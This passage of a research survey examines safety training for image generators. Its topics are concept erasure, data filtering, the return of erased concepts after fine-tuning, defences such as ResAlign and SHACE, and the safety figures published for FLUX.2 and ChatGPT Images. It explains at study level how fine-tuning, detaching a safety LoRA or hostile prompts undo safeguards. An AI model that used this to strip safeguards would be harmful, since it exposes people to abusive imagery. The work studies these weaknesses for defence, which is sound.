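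A user of an open-weight model can undo a change to the text encoder by restoring the public original, much as they can remove AlignGuard's LoRA. Fine-tuning can also bring back concepts erased from the denoiser.

### When a name is enough

Erasure suits cases where one name covers everything the developer wants to remove and every picture of it is unwanted. An artist's style is the clearest example. In ESD's user study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by a given artist. Erasure lowered the average rating for the model's imitations from 3.21 to 1.12. Erasure also suits a service that wants no nudity at all, but not a medical publisher.

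Even a simple concept can have more than one name, but a developer who lists synonyms to erase has to stop before reaching words with innocent uses. *CRCE* (2025) criticizes ESD for targeting a single concept without regard to related ones. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) attributes Safe-CLIP's loss of general ability to forcing each unsafe caption towards one fixed safe target, and instead redirects captions to the nearest safe alternative. This recovered up to 8.0% in image-classification accuracy, but the resulting generator scored 60.7 on the TIFA benchmark, barely above Safe-CLIP's 60.1.

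Some harms have no visual form that can be named. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* tested ESD on offensive words written inside otherwise ordinary pictures. ESD suppressed the words poorly, and stronger training also damaged the model's ability to write harmless text.

Erasure is harder still when the harm comes from a combination of concepts. A picture of a real politician in a prison cell may be defamatory, though neither concept is harmful alone. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) argues that erasure must fail in such cases, because removing neither concept leaves the harmful picture available and removing either one also removes legitimate pictures. Better-targeted edits may reduce this problem. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) reports fewer side effects on prompts that combine several concepts.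 Its method changes only the text embeddings and needs no training, but someone must still choose a concept to remove.

A developer could try to erase the combination itself, since UCE accepts any phrase. But 1,000 harmless concepts form 499,500 pairs, and 500 UCE edits were enough to ruin the model. A reward or filter that checks the finished image doesn't need a list of pairs, as long as it can recognize the combination.

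## Why harmful output persists after tuning

Even the most effective tuning methods leave some harmful output. With SAGE, for example, about 1% of hostile prompts still produced harmful images in its main test. This is partly because the training data and the text encoder shape what the model draws before any tuning begins. Tuning also covers only the harms its developer had in mind, and people who download a model often train it again, which can undo the tuning.

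### Training data and the text encoder

To measure how much the pretraining data matters, Friedrich and colleagues trained one model design on seven mixtures of images. The model combined a flow-matching denoiser with 1.2 billion weights and a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. The full collection had 7.94 million images, of which LlavaGuard flagged about 96,000, or 1.2%, as unsafe. For the other mixtures, the team removed the flagged images, repeated them, or took smaller samples. They kept the rest of the training recipe the same and gave the models no safety tuning, so the results concern the data and the encoder, not post-training.

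Each model then generated images from 1,000 benign and 9,000 hostile prompts, with LlavaGuard as the main judge.

| Training images | Flagged as unsafe | Unsafe output, benign prompts | Unsafe output, hostile prompts | Unsafe output, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
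| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 0.6% | 23.8% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 1.5% | 29.0% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 23.5% |

Training on more flagged images led to more unsafe output, though the effect levelled off once they made up 5% of the training data. The whole increase came from hostile prompts. With benign prompts, the rate of unsafe output stayed near 1% for every mixture, and Friedrich and colleagues attribute that 1% to classifier error. A developer who tested these models only with benign prompts would miss the increase.

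The proportion of flagged images mattered more than their number. The mixture of 1 million images with 9.6% flagged contained the same 96,000 flagged images as the full collection, but its unsafe-output rate was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% for the full collection. When only 12,000 of the 1 million images were flagged, the rate was 21.5%, close to that of the full collection. The smallest mixture did worse than expected from its proportion of flagged images, perhaps because 100,000 images were too few to train the model well.

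The difference between filtered and unfiltered data was larger than the variation between runs. The team trained five models on each mixture and generated images from each model with five random seeds. The highest rate with filtered data was 20.1%, and the lowest with unfiltered data was 20.6%. However, the true variation is uncertain. For both mixtures, the first row and the first column of the published grid of results contain the same five numbers, which looks like a copying error.

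Filtering the training images helped most with harms that are directly visible in an image. Sexual content and nudity in the output rose steadily with the proportion of flagged training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Tripling the denoiser's size hardly changed the results, and filtering did not measurably reduce image quality.

The 16.6% from a model whose training data contained no flagged images still needs explaining. Friedrich and colleagues suspected the text encoder, which had been trained separately on web data, so they repeated the training with CLIP and with its safety-trained version, Safe-CLIP.

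| Text encoder | Unsafe output, no flagged images | Unsafe output, 1.2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The fairest comparison is between CLIP and Safe-CLIP, which share a design. Safety training of the encoder reduced the rate by about a third, from 14.7% to 9.6%. Filtering the images reduced it by about 3 to 4 more points with every encoder. But these denoisers were trained with their encoders from the start. A developer who wants the same benefit has to choose the encoder before pretraining, because a denoiser trained with one encoder can't easily be switched to another.

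The encoder is probably not the only cause, since the denoiser still has to learn from images how things look. The denoiser may also combine harmless parts. A model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid may be able to draw a stabbing even if none appeared in its training images. Friedrich and colleagues leave this question to future research.

Another possibility is that the filtered data still contained harmful images. On a sample of training images, the other three judges agreed with LlavaGuard only 62% to 70% of the time. Data that LlavaGuard passes as safe may therefore include many images that another judge would flag as unsafe. LlavaGuard also makes mistakes when it scores the output, so some of the 16.6% may be harmless.

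The training images came from other image generators, mainly Flux and Midjourney. A model trained on them can pick up those generators' tendencies, including mildly sexualized figures that no classifier flags. The images may also contain less extreme material than images scraped from the web. Training on web data would probably change the results in the same direction, but the exact percentages may differ.

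Friedrich and colleagues also tested a series of open-weight models released between 2022 and 2026 and found that newer ones generally had higher unsafe-output rates. This could happen even if their developers took just as much care, because a more capable model follows a hostile prompt more exactly and produces more realistic images, which a judge flags more often. Developers also define harm differently, so a model whose developer focused on preventing illegal material can do badly on a test with broader categories.

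Filtering is also imperfect in practice. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, describes a study led by Ana-Maria Cretu at CISPA, a German centre for security research, of a proposal to remove all images of children from training data so that models cannot produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The team compared more than twenty automated ways of finding such images and reports a detection rate of about 94%. At that rate, about 600,000 of every 10 million images of children would remain. In tests with a harmless substitute subject, filtering made the images harder to obtain, but not hard enough to stop a determined user. It also affected other subjects. Models trained on filtered data drew noticeably older women when asked for a "mother".

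### Harm outside the target

Early image generators could not write legibly, so their developers had little reason to worry about offensive words in images. Newer models write much better. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* reports that Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL, Flux and DeepFloyd IF all readily drew insults, slurs and sexual terms when the prompt supplied them. The rest of the image can be innocent, such as a panda holding up a placard.

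The paper's benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 218 prompt templates with 437 offensive words, each paired with a harmless word of similar meaning. It reserves 100 of the pairs for testing.

Detectors designed to find harmful scenes often miss images whose harm comes from the text in them. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 46% of such images from Flux and 27% from SDXL. A program that read the words in the picture and passed them to a toxicity classifier flagged 91% for Flux and 50% for SDXL. It often failed when the generator misspelled a word, even though people could still recognize it. Checking the text alone also isn't enough because some words are offensive only in combination with a particular picture. Nudity detectors don't measure this kind of harm, so a low unsafe-output rate from one isn't evidence that a model avoids it.

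Existing tuning methods did not solve the problem either. Safe-CLIP made offensive words in generated images harder to read but did much the same to harmless ones. AURA, which was developed for language models and dampens the neurons most associated with toxic text, also made both kinds of words harder to read.

The paper's own remedy trains the denoiser on pairs of images that differ only in one written word. To make each pair, the researchers generated an image containing an offensive word, then used an editing method to replace the word. During training, the denoiser receives the offensive image with noise added, along with the original offensive prompt, and has to reconstruct the harmless image. Training changes only a LoRA on the few attention layers that previous research had linked to written text. When the researchers trained all the attention layers of that type instead, the training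 had almost no effect on offensive words in Stable Diffusion 3.

One way to measure the result is to count how many characters separate the intended word from the text that a program reads in the image. A good method should raise this number for offensive words and leave it low for harmless ones. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 3:

| Method | Harmless words: before → after | Offensive words: before → after |
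|---|---|---|
| AURA | 2.30 → 7.70 | 1.40 → 10.40 |
| Safe-CLIP | 2.30 → 8.90 | 1.40 → 9.34 |
| Tuning on paired images | 2.30 → 7.92 | 1.40 → 8.37 |

By this measure, the new method is no better than AURA. Because some images contain long passages, the researchers prefer a count that compares the intended word only with the closest stretch of text. On that count, paired-image tuning raised the distance from 1.00 to 7.90 for offensive words and from 1.70 to 6.50 for harmless ones. But the published figures for AURA and Safe-CLIP are inconsistent, so the claim that the new method beats them is uncertain. For example, the paper lists a rise from 1.00 to 1.56 as an increase of 2.56.

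A user study gives clearer evidence of the new method's effects. Participants judged whether images contained unsafe text and whether harmless text was readable.

| Words in the prompt | Recognized before tuning | Recognized after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 78.67% | 26.56% |
| Offensive, misspelled | 76.41% | 11.45% |
| Harmless | 83.43% | 55.40% |

Tuning reduced recognition of offensive words by about two-thirds, but it also reduced recognition of harmless words by a third. That loss might be unacceptable in a service for designing posters. More than a quarter of the offensive words remained recognizable, even though the training targeted only offensive words.

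A model that gains a new ability can produce harms that earlier tuning never covered. For example, one that learns to render words in images can produce offensive text. Even for harms that the tuning targeted, determined users can find wording that the training missed.

### When erased concepts return

Many people fine-tune open-weight models on their own pictures, for example to draw a particular dog or imitate a cartoon style. Friedrich and colleagues tested something similar by training all seven of their models for another 20,000 steps on about 3,100 attractive images that none of the four judges had flagged. The unsafe-output rate rose in every model, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. It rose from 16.6% to 25.3% in the model trained on fully filtered data and from 20.6% to 26.6% in the model trained on data with 1.2% flagged images, so the benefit of filtering shrank from 4.0 points to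 1.3.

Those models had no safety tuning to lose. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the extra training raised the measured rate by making the images more realistic. Later training can also restore a concept that a developer has erased from a model. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*.

Researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned each model on other images from the same domain. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of different celebrities. The table gives the share of test images that still showed the erased content for four of the methods: ESD, MACE, UCE and EraseDiff, which also retrains the denoiser.

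| Method | Celebrities: before → after | Objects: before → after | Unsafe content: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the erasure by ESD and EraseDiff in the object test. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 training steps on 250 images were enough to cause some resurgence. Some models also drew an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one, such as a car instead of an airplane.

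UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights instead of training them, was the most stable method. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because it maps a celebrity's name directly to a general idea such as "a person". But its stability on unsafe content means little, because it had barely suppressed that content before. The celebrity and object tests were fairly demanding, since training on new portraits teaches a model about faces in general and could help it recover the erased ones.

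To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a simplified denoiser whose estimate of the noise is a matrix W multiplied by the noisy image x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε. Suppose that erasure has removed the model's response along certain directions, C, which represent the concept. Every noisy training image contains some noise along C, whatever the picture shows, and the erased model no longer predicts that noise. Ordinary training therefore finds an error there and starts to correct it. They prove that the part of the gradient along C, written P_C ∇L, satisfies

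‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 · √(1 − α_t) · √γ

where γ measures the overlap between C and the directions that fine-tuning changes. They conclude that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. The formula supports a weaker claim, because they define γ by the fine-tuning direction that overlaps least with C. If even one direction has no overlap, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Real denoisers are also far from linear, as the team acknowledges.

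Training images from a different domain can have the same effect. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on three sets of cartoon images. The researchers checked by hand that none of the images openly showed exposed body parts. The Pokémon and Naruto sets are common in tutorials, while the set from Danbooru, an anime site, was closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The original model showed exposed body parts in 56.5% of test images.

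| How the erasure and later training worked | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changed all the weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| Both used a LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| Both used a LoRA, with the safety LoRA detached during fine-tuning | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

Nudity returned early in the fine-tuning, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues infer that the weights first move back towards their original values. Subtracting the fine-tuning LoRA from the original model made nudity less common, which supports this inference. The LoRA had apparently learned the opposite of the safety training as well as how to draw cartoons.

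The researchers also fine-tuned FLUX.1, a newer model, on the Pokémon images. Its developer has not described what safety training it received. When prompts mentioned a signature, the share of images containing one rose from 3% to 25% after fine-tuning, although no training image had one. The figures in their examples also wore less clothing, but the paper gives no rate for this.

### Protecting a model from later training

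The last row of the Kim team's table shows their remedy, Modular LoRA. The developer stores the safety training in its own LoRA, ΔW_safe, and detaches it while a second LoRA, ΔW_ft, learns the new style from the original weights W₀. The final model combines all three:

W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

Because the safety LoRA is absent during fine-tuning, the second LoRA has nothing to reverse. After training on the three cartoon sets, an average of 6.1% of images showed exposed body parts, compared with 17.1% when the safety LoRA stayed attached during training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this procedure. The procedure offers less protection for open-weight models, because anyone who can detach the safety LoRA can also leave it off. It also conflicts with AlignGuard's advice to merge the safety LoRA into the weights before release.

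ResAlign takes future fine-tuning into account during the safety training itself. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, minimize

H(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [ H(θ_FT) − H(θ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and θ_FT is the weights after simulated fine-tuning. H measures how well the model can still reconstruct harmful images, and R measures how far its response to harmless prompts has drifted from the original model's. The last term penalizes any harmful ability that fine-tuning restores.

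Suppose one candidate model has a harm score of 1 now and 5 after fine-tuning, while another scores 2 now and 3 afterwards. Ordinary safety training would favor the first. With β = 1 and equal drift, the formula gives totals of 5 and 3, so ResAlign favors the second.

The difficult part is working out how a change to θ would affect θ_FT, which depends on every step of the simulated training. To avoid storing all those steps, Li, Gu and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a search for weights that fit the new images while staying close to the starting point:

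θ_FT = the θ′ that minimizes L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and γ here sets how far the weights may move. This lets the program estimate the effect from the end point alone. The program repeats the simulation with different datasets, training methods and settings so that the protection doesn't depend on any one of them.

A third defence, SHACE, restricts which parts of the model erasure can change. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, units that each carry out part of the attention calculation. The outputs of some heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. After an erased model was fine-tuned, those heads also ended up closer to their original outputs than the others did. The researchers reasoned that an erasure that relies on those heads would be easy to undo. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable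 heads while it erases a concept with a loss similar to ESD's, so the changes are made in the rest of the network.

Researchers compared the defences by erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuning each model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. They used three common fine-tuning methods, including LoRA and DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. The next table also includes Co-Erasing, which uses example images as well as text to erase a concept. Its last column covers prompts that an attack program had altered.

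| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | Altered prompts: before → after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 76% → 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 86% → 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 12% → 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 38% → 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 14% → 26% |

Fine-tuning on four dog photographs reversed much of Co-Erasing's suppression of harmful images, although it had matched SHACE beforehand. ResAlign's rates of harmful output changed least, while SHACE's remained the lowest. The test inflates the absolute rates by counting images that show bare feet, armpits or a belly as failures, but this affects comparisons between the methods less.

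UCE was the most stable method in the earlier test with celebrities, but here its rate for nudity nearly doubled. After UCE erased Van Gogh's style, DreamBooth left the rate at 2%. This fits Suriyakumar and colleagues' explanation that UCE works best when a concept depends on a name. Nudity can appear in response to many prompts that never mention it.

SHACE's results also hold up under other conditions. After SHACE erased guns, the rate on unaltered prompts was only 8% following 600 steps of DreamBooth, and 4% with two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads. The model could still learn to draw the dog about as well as the original.

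The explanation based on stable heads is less convincing. In a separate comparison, the team erased the concept of guns from the model while freezing different sets of heads, then fine-tuned the model with DreamBooth.

| Heads frozen during erasure | Unaltered prompts: before → after | Altered prompts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
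| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

Freezing any 30 attention heads during erasure prevented most of the resurgence of harmful images on unaltered prompts. Freezing the most stable heads led to much lower rates of harmful images on altered prompts, but most of that advantage already existed before fine-tuning. Persistence may therefore depend more on how much of the network can change during erasure than on which heads are frozen.

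Most of this evidence comes from older Stable Diffusion models and from concept erasure. It is less clear how well safety training with preference pairs or rewards survives later fine-tuning. AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 both store their training in a LoRA, as Kim and colleagues did with ESD, so the same test is worth running on them.

All three defences mainly address fine-tuning for harmless purposes. Someone who trains a model on the erased content is harder to stop, and Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee protection against this. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), deliberate retraining quickly restored an erased painting style in most of the models tested; AdvUnlearn was the most resistant.

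## What developers measured in released systems

Companies can test safety training on newer models than most academic studies use, and with far more computing power, but they publish little about how well it works. Ana-Maria Cretu of CISPA, who led the study on removing images of children from training data, notes that many companies support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how effective those are. Two companies have published figures that help to separate the generator's behavior from the effect of its filters. They are Black Forest Labs, which lets anyone download the weights of many of its Flux models, and OpenAI, which keeps its generators behind several layers of filters.

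### FLUX.2 before and after safety training

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 as five open-weight models, a large one called dev and four smaller ones called klein. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) describes how the company filtered nude and pornographic images out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. It doesn't name the training method, so outsiders can't tell whether the company used concept erasure, preference pairs, rewards or some mixture.

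The company commissioned Cinder, an outside testing firm, to attack early, intermediate and final versions of the models with about 3,800 prompts. Some prompts asked for a forbidden image directly, and others hid the request in a harmless context or used indirect language. Some included a photograph and asked the model to undress the person or make them look younger. Human reviewers labelled the results, considering how old the person looked and whether a real person was still identifiable. A detector of exposed body parts can't measure either of these.

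Black Forest Labs reports that post-training reduced vulnerabilities by 77–98% compared with earlier checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). All five released models also had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. The company discusses filters separately, as a way to remove most of the remaining vulnerabilities, so the reduction appears to come from changes to the models' weights. If so, post-training can suppress a narrow class of harmful images in a capable modern generator, which the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not show.

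The company published only relative rates, so it is unclear how many harmful images remain. A 77% reduction would leave 11.5% of attacks succeeding if half had succeeded against an earlier checkpoint, or about 1.2% if 5% had. The chart comparing FLUX.2 with its competitors is also relative, with the most vulnerable model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, as the reference point.

The cause of the reduction is also not entirely certain. The klein models are distilled, meaning the company trained them to imitate a larger or slower model, and Cinder tested versions from before and after distillation. The klein models had the fewest vulnerabilities, and distillation may have contributed to that.

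According to the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company also did further safety fine-tuning in response to the outside testers' findings and then had the dev model tested a final time with about 2,800 prompts. The company doesn't say how much these prompts overlapped with the earlier ones. The final result would overstate the protection against new attacks if the two sets closely resembled each other.

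The company also didn't report whether safety training made its models worse in other ways. It compared the finished models' general quality with that of competitors' models, but not with that of its own models before safety training. Labellers noted when a model ignored the prompt, cropped the picture or obscured part of it, and the company used these notes to refine the training. It didn't publish how often each happened, or how often the models did these things in response to legitimate requests, such as one for a medical illustration.

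The test covered only two kinds of sexual harm. Friedrich, who works at Black Forest Labs, and colleagues found that among newer open-weight models, unsafe output rose most steeply for hate and self-harm, while nudity stayed flat. They think this fits a pattern of developers filtering sexual content and paying less attention to other harmful content.

For open-weight models, the most important gap in the evaluation is resistance to later fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not measure this directly, but expects that removing the safeguards will take more skill, data and computation than with other models. That may be true, but it needs testing, because erased concepts have returned in other models after fine-tuning on harmless cartoons. The dev model's licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand. Two of the klein models have the permissive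 Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition.

### Two modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's users can't download its image generators. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers first check the request. A separate safety model then checks the text and images sent to the generator, and finally the picture it produces. The product's *System Card* (2026) is unusual because it reports separate measurements for the generator and the filters.

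OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies and let the system generate images from them. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then calculated how many of the violating images the filters would have caught. OpenAI tested both an instant mode and the thinking mode, which is trained to make hostile requests safe, reasons about each request before drawing, and can search the web.

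| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating images at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images neither check caught | 27 | 58 |
| Undetected images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

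Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as instant mode, but the rate of violating images reaching the user would have been almost the same. That rate is the share of images that violate policy multiplied by the share of those that the filters miss, which is 22.0% × 3.9% for instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5% for thinking mode. The first share was lower in thinking mode by a factor of 3.3, but the second was higher by a factor of 3.2.

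For every 1,000 images, instant mode produced about 220 violating ones, of which the filters caught 211 and missed 9. Thinking mode produced 67, of which the filters caught 58 and missed 8. Nearly all of the reduction of 153 was in the kind of images that the filters already caught.

This is probably because both defences work best on the same prompts. Blatant requests are easy for thinking mode to recognize and make safe, and easy for the filters to block. The requests that get past thinking mode tend to be subtle, so the filters catch a smaller share of them. The prompt check's results support this explanation, since the check recognized 77.2% of the requests behind instant mode's violating images but only 47.8% of those behind thinking mode's. If the two defences had been independent, the filters would have missed about 18 of thinking mode's 464 violating images instead of 58.

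Safety training is still useful in a filtered product, and it would matter more if the filter failed or a developer released the model without one. But a developer can't estimate its benefit in a filtered product by multiplying the success rates of the training and the filter as though they were independent.

The final rates are also uncertain because they depend on only 27 and 58 images. If the images were independent, the true change between the modes could range from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 50%. The real uncertainty is larger because OpenAI ran the same prompts through thinking mode repeatedly to collect enough violating images. A threefold fall in the final rate would still be hard to reconcile with these counts. The grader and the safety model also both come from OpenAI. If both miss the same harmful images, those images would count as safe in every row of the table.

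### Safe completions

OpenAI calls the training behind the thinking mode's behaviour "safe completions". It developed the method for text models, as an alternative to training them either to comply or to refuse. The method focuses on whether the output is safe rather than whether the request looks malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages. The model first learns from examples that reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalizes unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe alternative.

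Drawing a safe version of a doubtful request suits plain image generators, which can't refuse. It could in principle also reduce wrongful refusals, a problem OpenAI had measured in an earlier product, the image generator in GPT-4o. Using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards, OpenAI (2025) compared its filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model. The refusals raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but they lowered the score for avoiding wrongful refusals by much more, from 94.1% to 85.6%.

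The card for Images 2.0 reports results only for hostile prompts, so it is unknown how often the thinking mode sanitizes legitimate requests. The card also omits how often the filters block acceptable images.

Comparing the two modes doesn't isolate the effect of safe-completion training, because the modes differ in other ways. Thinking mode adds reasoning, web search and other tools, and it expands a short prompt into a more detailed plan for the picture. Any of these could make a violating image less likely. To isolate the training's effect, OpenAI would have to test thinking mode without that training, using the same tools and prompts.

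It is also unclear which part of the system changed. The thinking mode could rewrite a request for a bloody assault as a request for a tense argument, which would lower the violation rate even if the generator were unchanged. The 6.7% figure therefore describes the language model and image generator together. It doesn't show that post-training removed the generator's ability to draw violating images, and a user who could send a hostile prompt directly to the generator might still get one.

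### Images 2.5, category by category

The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives results for separate kinds of harm. OpenAI sorted the outcomes of its hostile prompts into three groups. Either the user received a safe image, the filters blocked the request or the image, or the user received a violating image. These are some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the product's two models:

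| Kind of harm | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

For sexual prompts, protection came almost entirely from blocking. The published figures don't show how often the generator would have produced violating images without the filters, because the card counts a prompt as blocked whether the filters stopped it before or after an image was generated. The generator's own rate could be anywhere from about 0.5%, if none of the blocked prompts would have led to a violating image, to about 90%, if all of them would have.

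The images graded safe in the other categories also have several possible explanations. The generator may have learned to draw a harmless version of a political or hateful request, the prompt may have been too vague to produce a violating image, or the grader may have missed the harm.

Sexual prompts had by far the lowest rate of safe images, but also one of the lowest rates of violating images reaching the user. Wrongdoing prompts had the highest rate of violating images reaching the user in the table. When a prompt did not give a safe image, a violating image reached the user in more than one in five cases for wrongdoing, compared with fewer than one in 170 for sexual prompts. A picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram or document, which would make it harder for a filter to catch than nudity.

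OpenAI also ran ChatGPT Images 2.0 on the same test. The share of violating images shown was 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Sunburst, but the difference was not statistically significant, overall or in any category. Some categories are small. For example, the extremism rates of 2.56% for Images 2.0 and zero for Sunburst match a set of 39 prompts in which Images 2.0 showed one violating image and Sunburst showed none.

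Safe images also rose significantly, from 75.2% to 77.0%, and blocks fell significantly, from 23.1% to 21.9%. This could be because the generator became safer and the filters had less to block, or because OpenAI made the filters less strict about harmless images. A count of violating images before filtering could distinguish these explanations. The Images 2.0 card included that count, but the new card doesn't.

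The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the rate in that product's own card. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the safeguards or the settings between the two tests, so the absolute rates in its cards are not comparable across releases.

### Harm that OpenAI's categories may miss

An outside test, *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different impression. It gave 11 image generators 669 requests for pictures that are harmful because of what they help someone do. Examples include forged records and a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children dangerous advice about medicine. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most requests, 5.38%, while xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 refused 1.05%.

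Three AI models rated how fully each image fulfilled the harmful purpose, from 1 to 5. Of the images GPT Image 2 produced, 94.62% scored above 4. OpenAI's figure of about 1% came from different prompts and a different definition of harm, so the two results don't conflict. OpenAI's low rate applies only to the harms its own test covered. The judges rated what the images showed and how usable they looked, but nobody tested whether the images would deceive a real person.

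Zhu and colleagues also ran safety classifiers on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful. LlavaGuard, the main judge in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, flagged 1.6% of them. GPT-5.4 flagged 62.6% when given a general safety policy. It flagged 90.8% when it checked separately for harmful content, real potential for harm and visual features that support the harmful use, an improvement that required no change to the image generator. In both setups, GPT-5.4 flagged none of 200 harmless images of similar types.

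### Models that understand more

On FVH-Bench, the generators that followed prompts most closely also produced the most harmful pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 systems. The test's design explains part of this correlation, because the prompts ask for something harmful and the same judges scored both prompt-following and harmfulness. But the result raises the question of whether models become less safe as they get better at understanding prompts.

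In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested open models without filters, so their results concern the generators themselves. They compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five unified models, which handle both language and images: Bagel, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. Each model generated ten images for each of 1,184 hostile prompts. The researchers judged the images with OpenAI's Moderation API, which agreed with human labels on 89.2% of a test sample.

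On long, descriptive prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced unsafe images 28.0% of the time, and its faster Turbo version 20.0%. The rates for unified models ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus-Pro. When the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese, the rate fell to zero for both Stable Diffusion models because they failed to process the Chinese text and produced damaged or unrelated pictures. VILA-U still produced unsafe images 24.3% of the time.

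Something similar happened in English. Leng and colleagues took 50 prompts with complicated wording from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and counted the images that were garbled or only displayed the words of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced such images 80.0% of the time and Turbo 66.0%, compared with at most 4.5% for any unified model. The judge rated 99.4% of these images safe. Even if every other image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was harmful, its measured unsafe-output rate on these prompts could hardly exceed 20%.

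To check whether safety training had caused the damage, the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones. The damage rates barely changed, at 75.5% and 66.5%. The low unsafe-output rates on these prompts therefore came largely from an inability to understand the language. A future version that understood it would lose that protection unless its developer added another safeguard.

The broader claim that unified models are less safe has weaker support. The models differ in training data, size and safety measures, as well as in how well they understand prompts. The result also depends on which classifier labels the images. The supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* repeats the comparison with a second classifier, whose labels matched people's on 73.5% of the test sample. That classifier labeled 38.3% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large unsafe on the long prompts,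 compared with 31.3% for Janus. Janus-Pro was still much worse than either, at 65.7%. The supplement describes the trend as consistent with the main results, but the order of some models is reversed.

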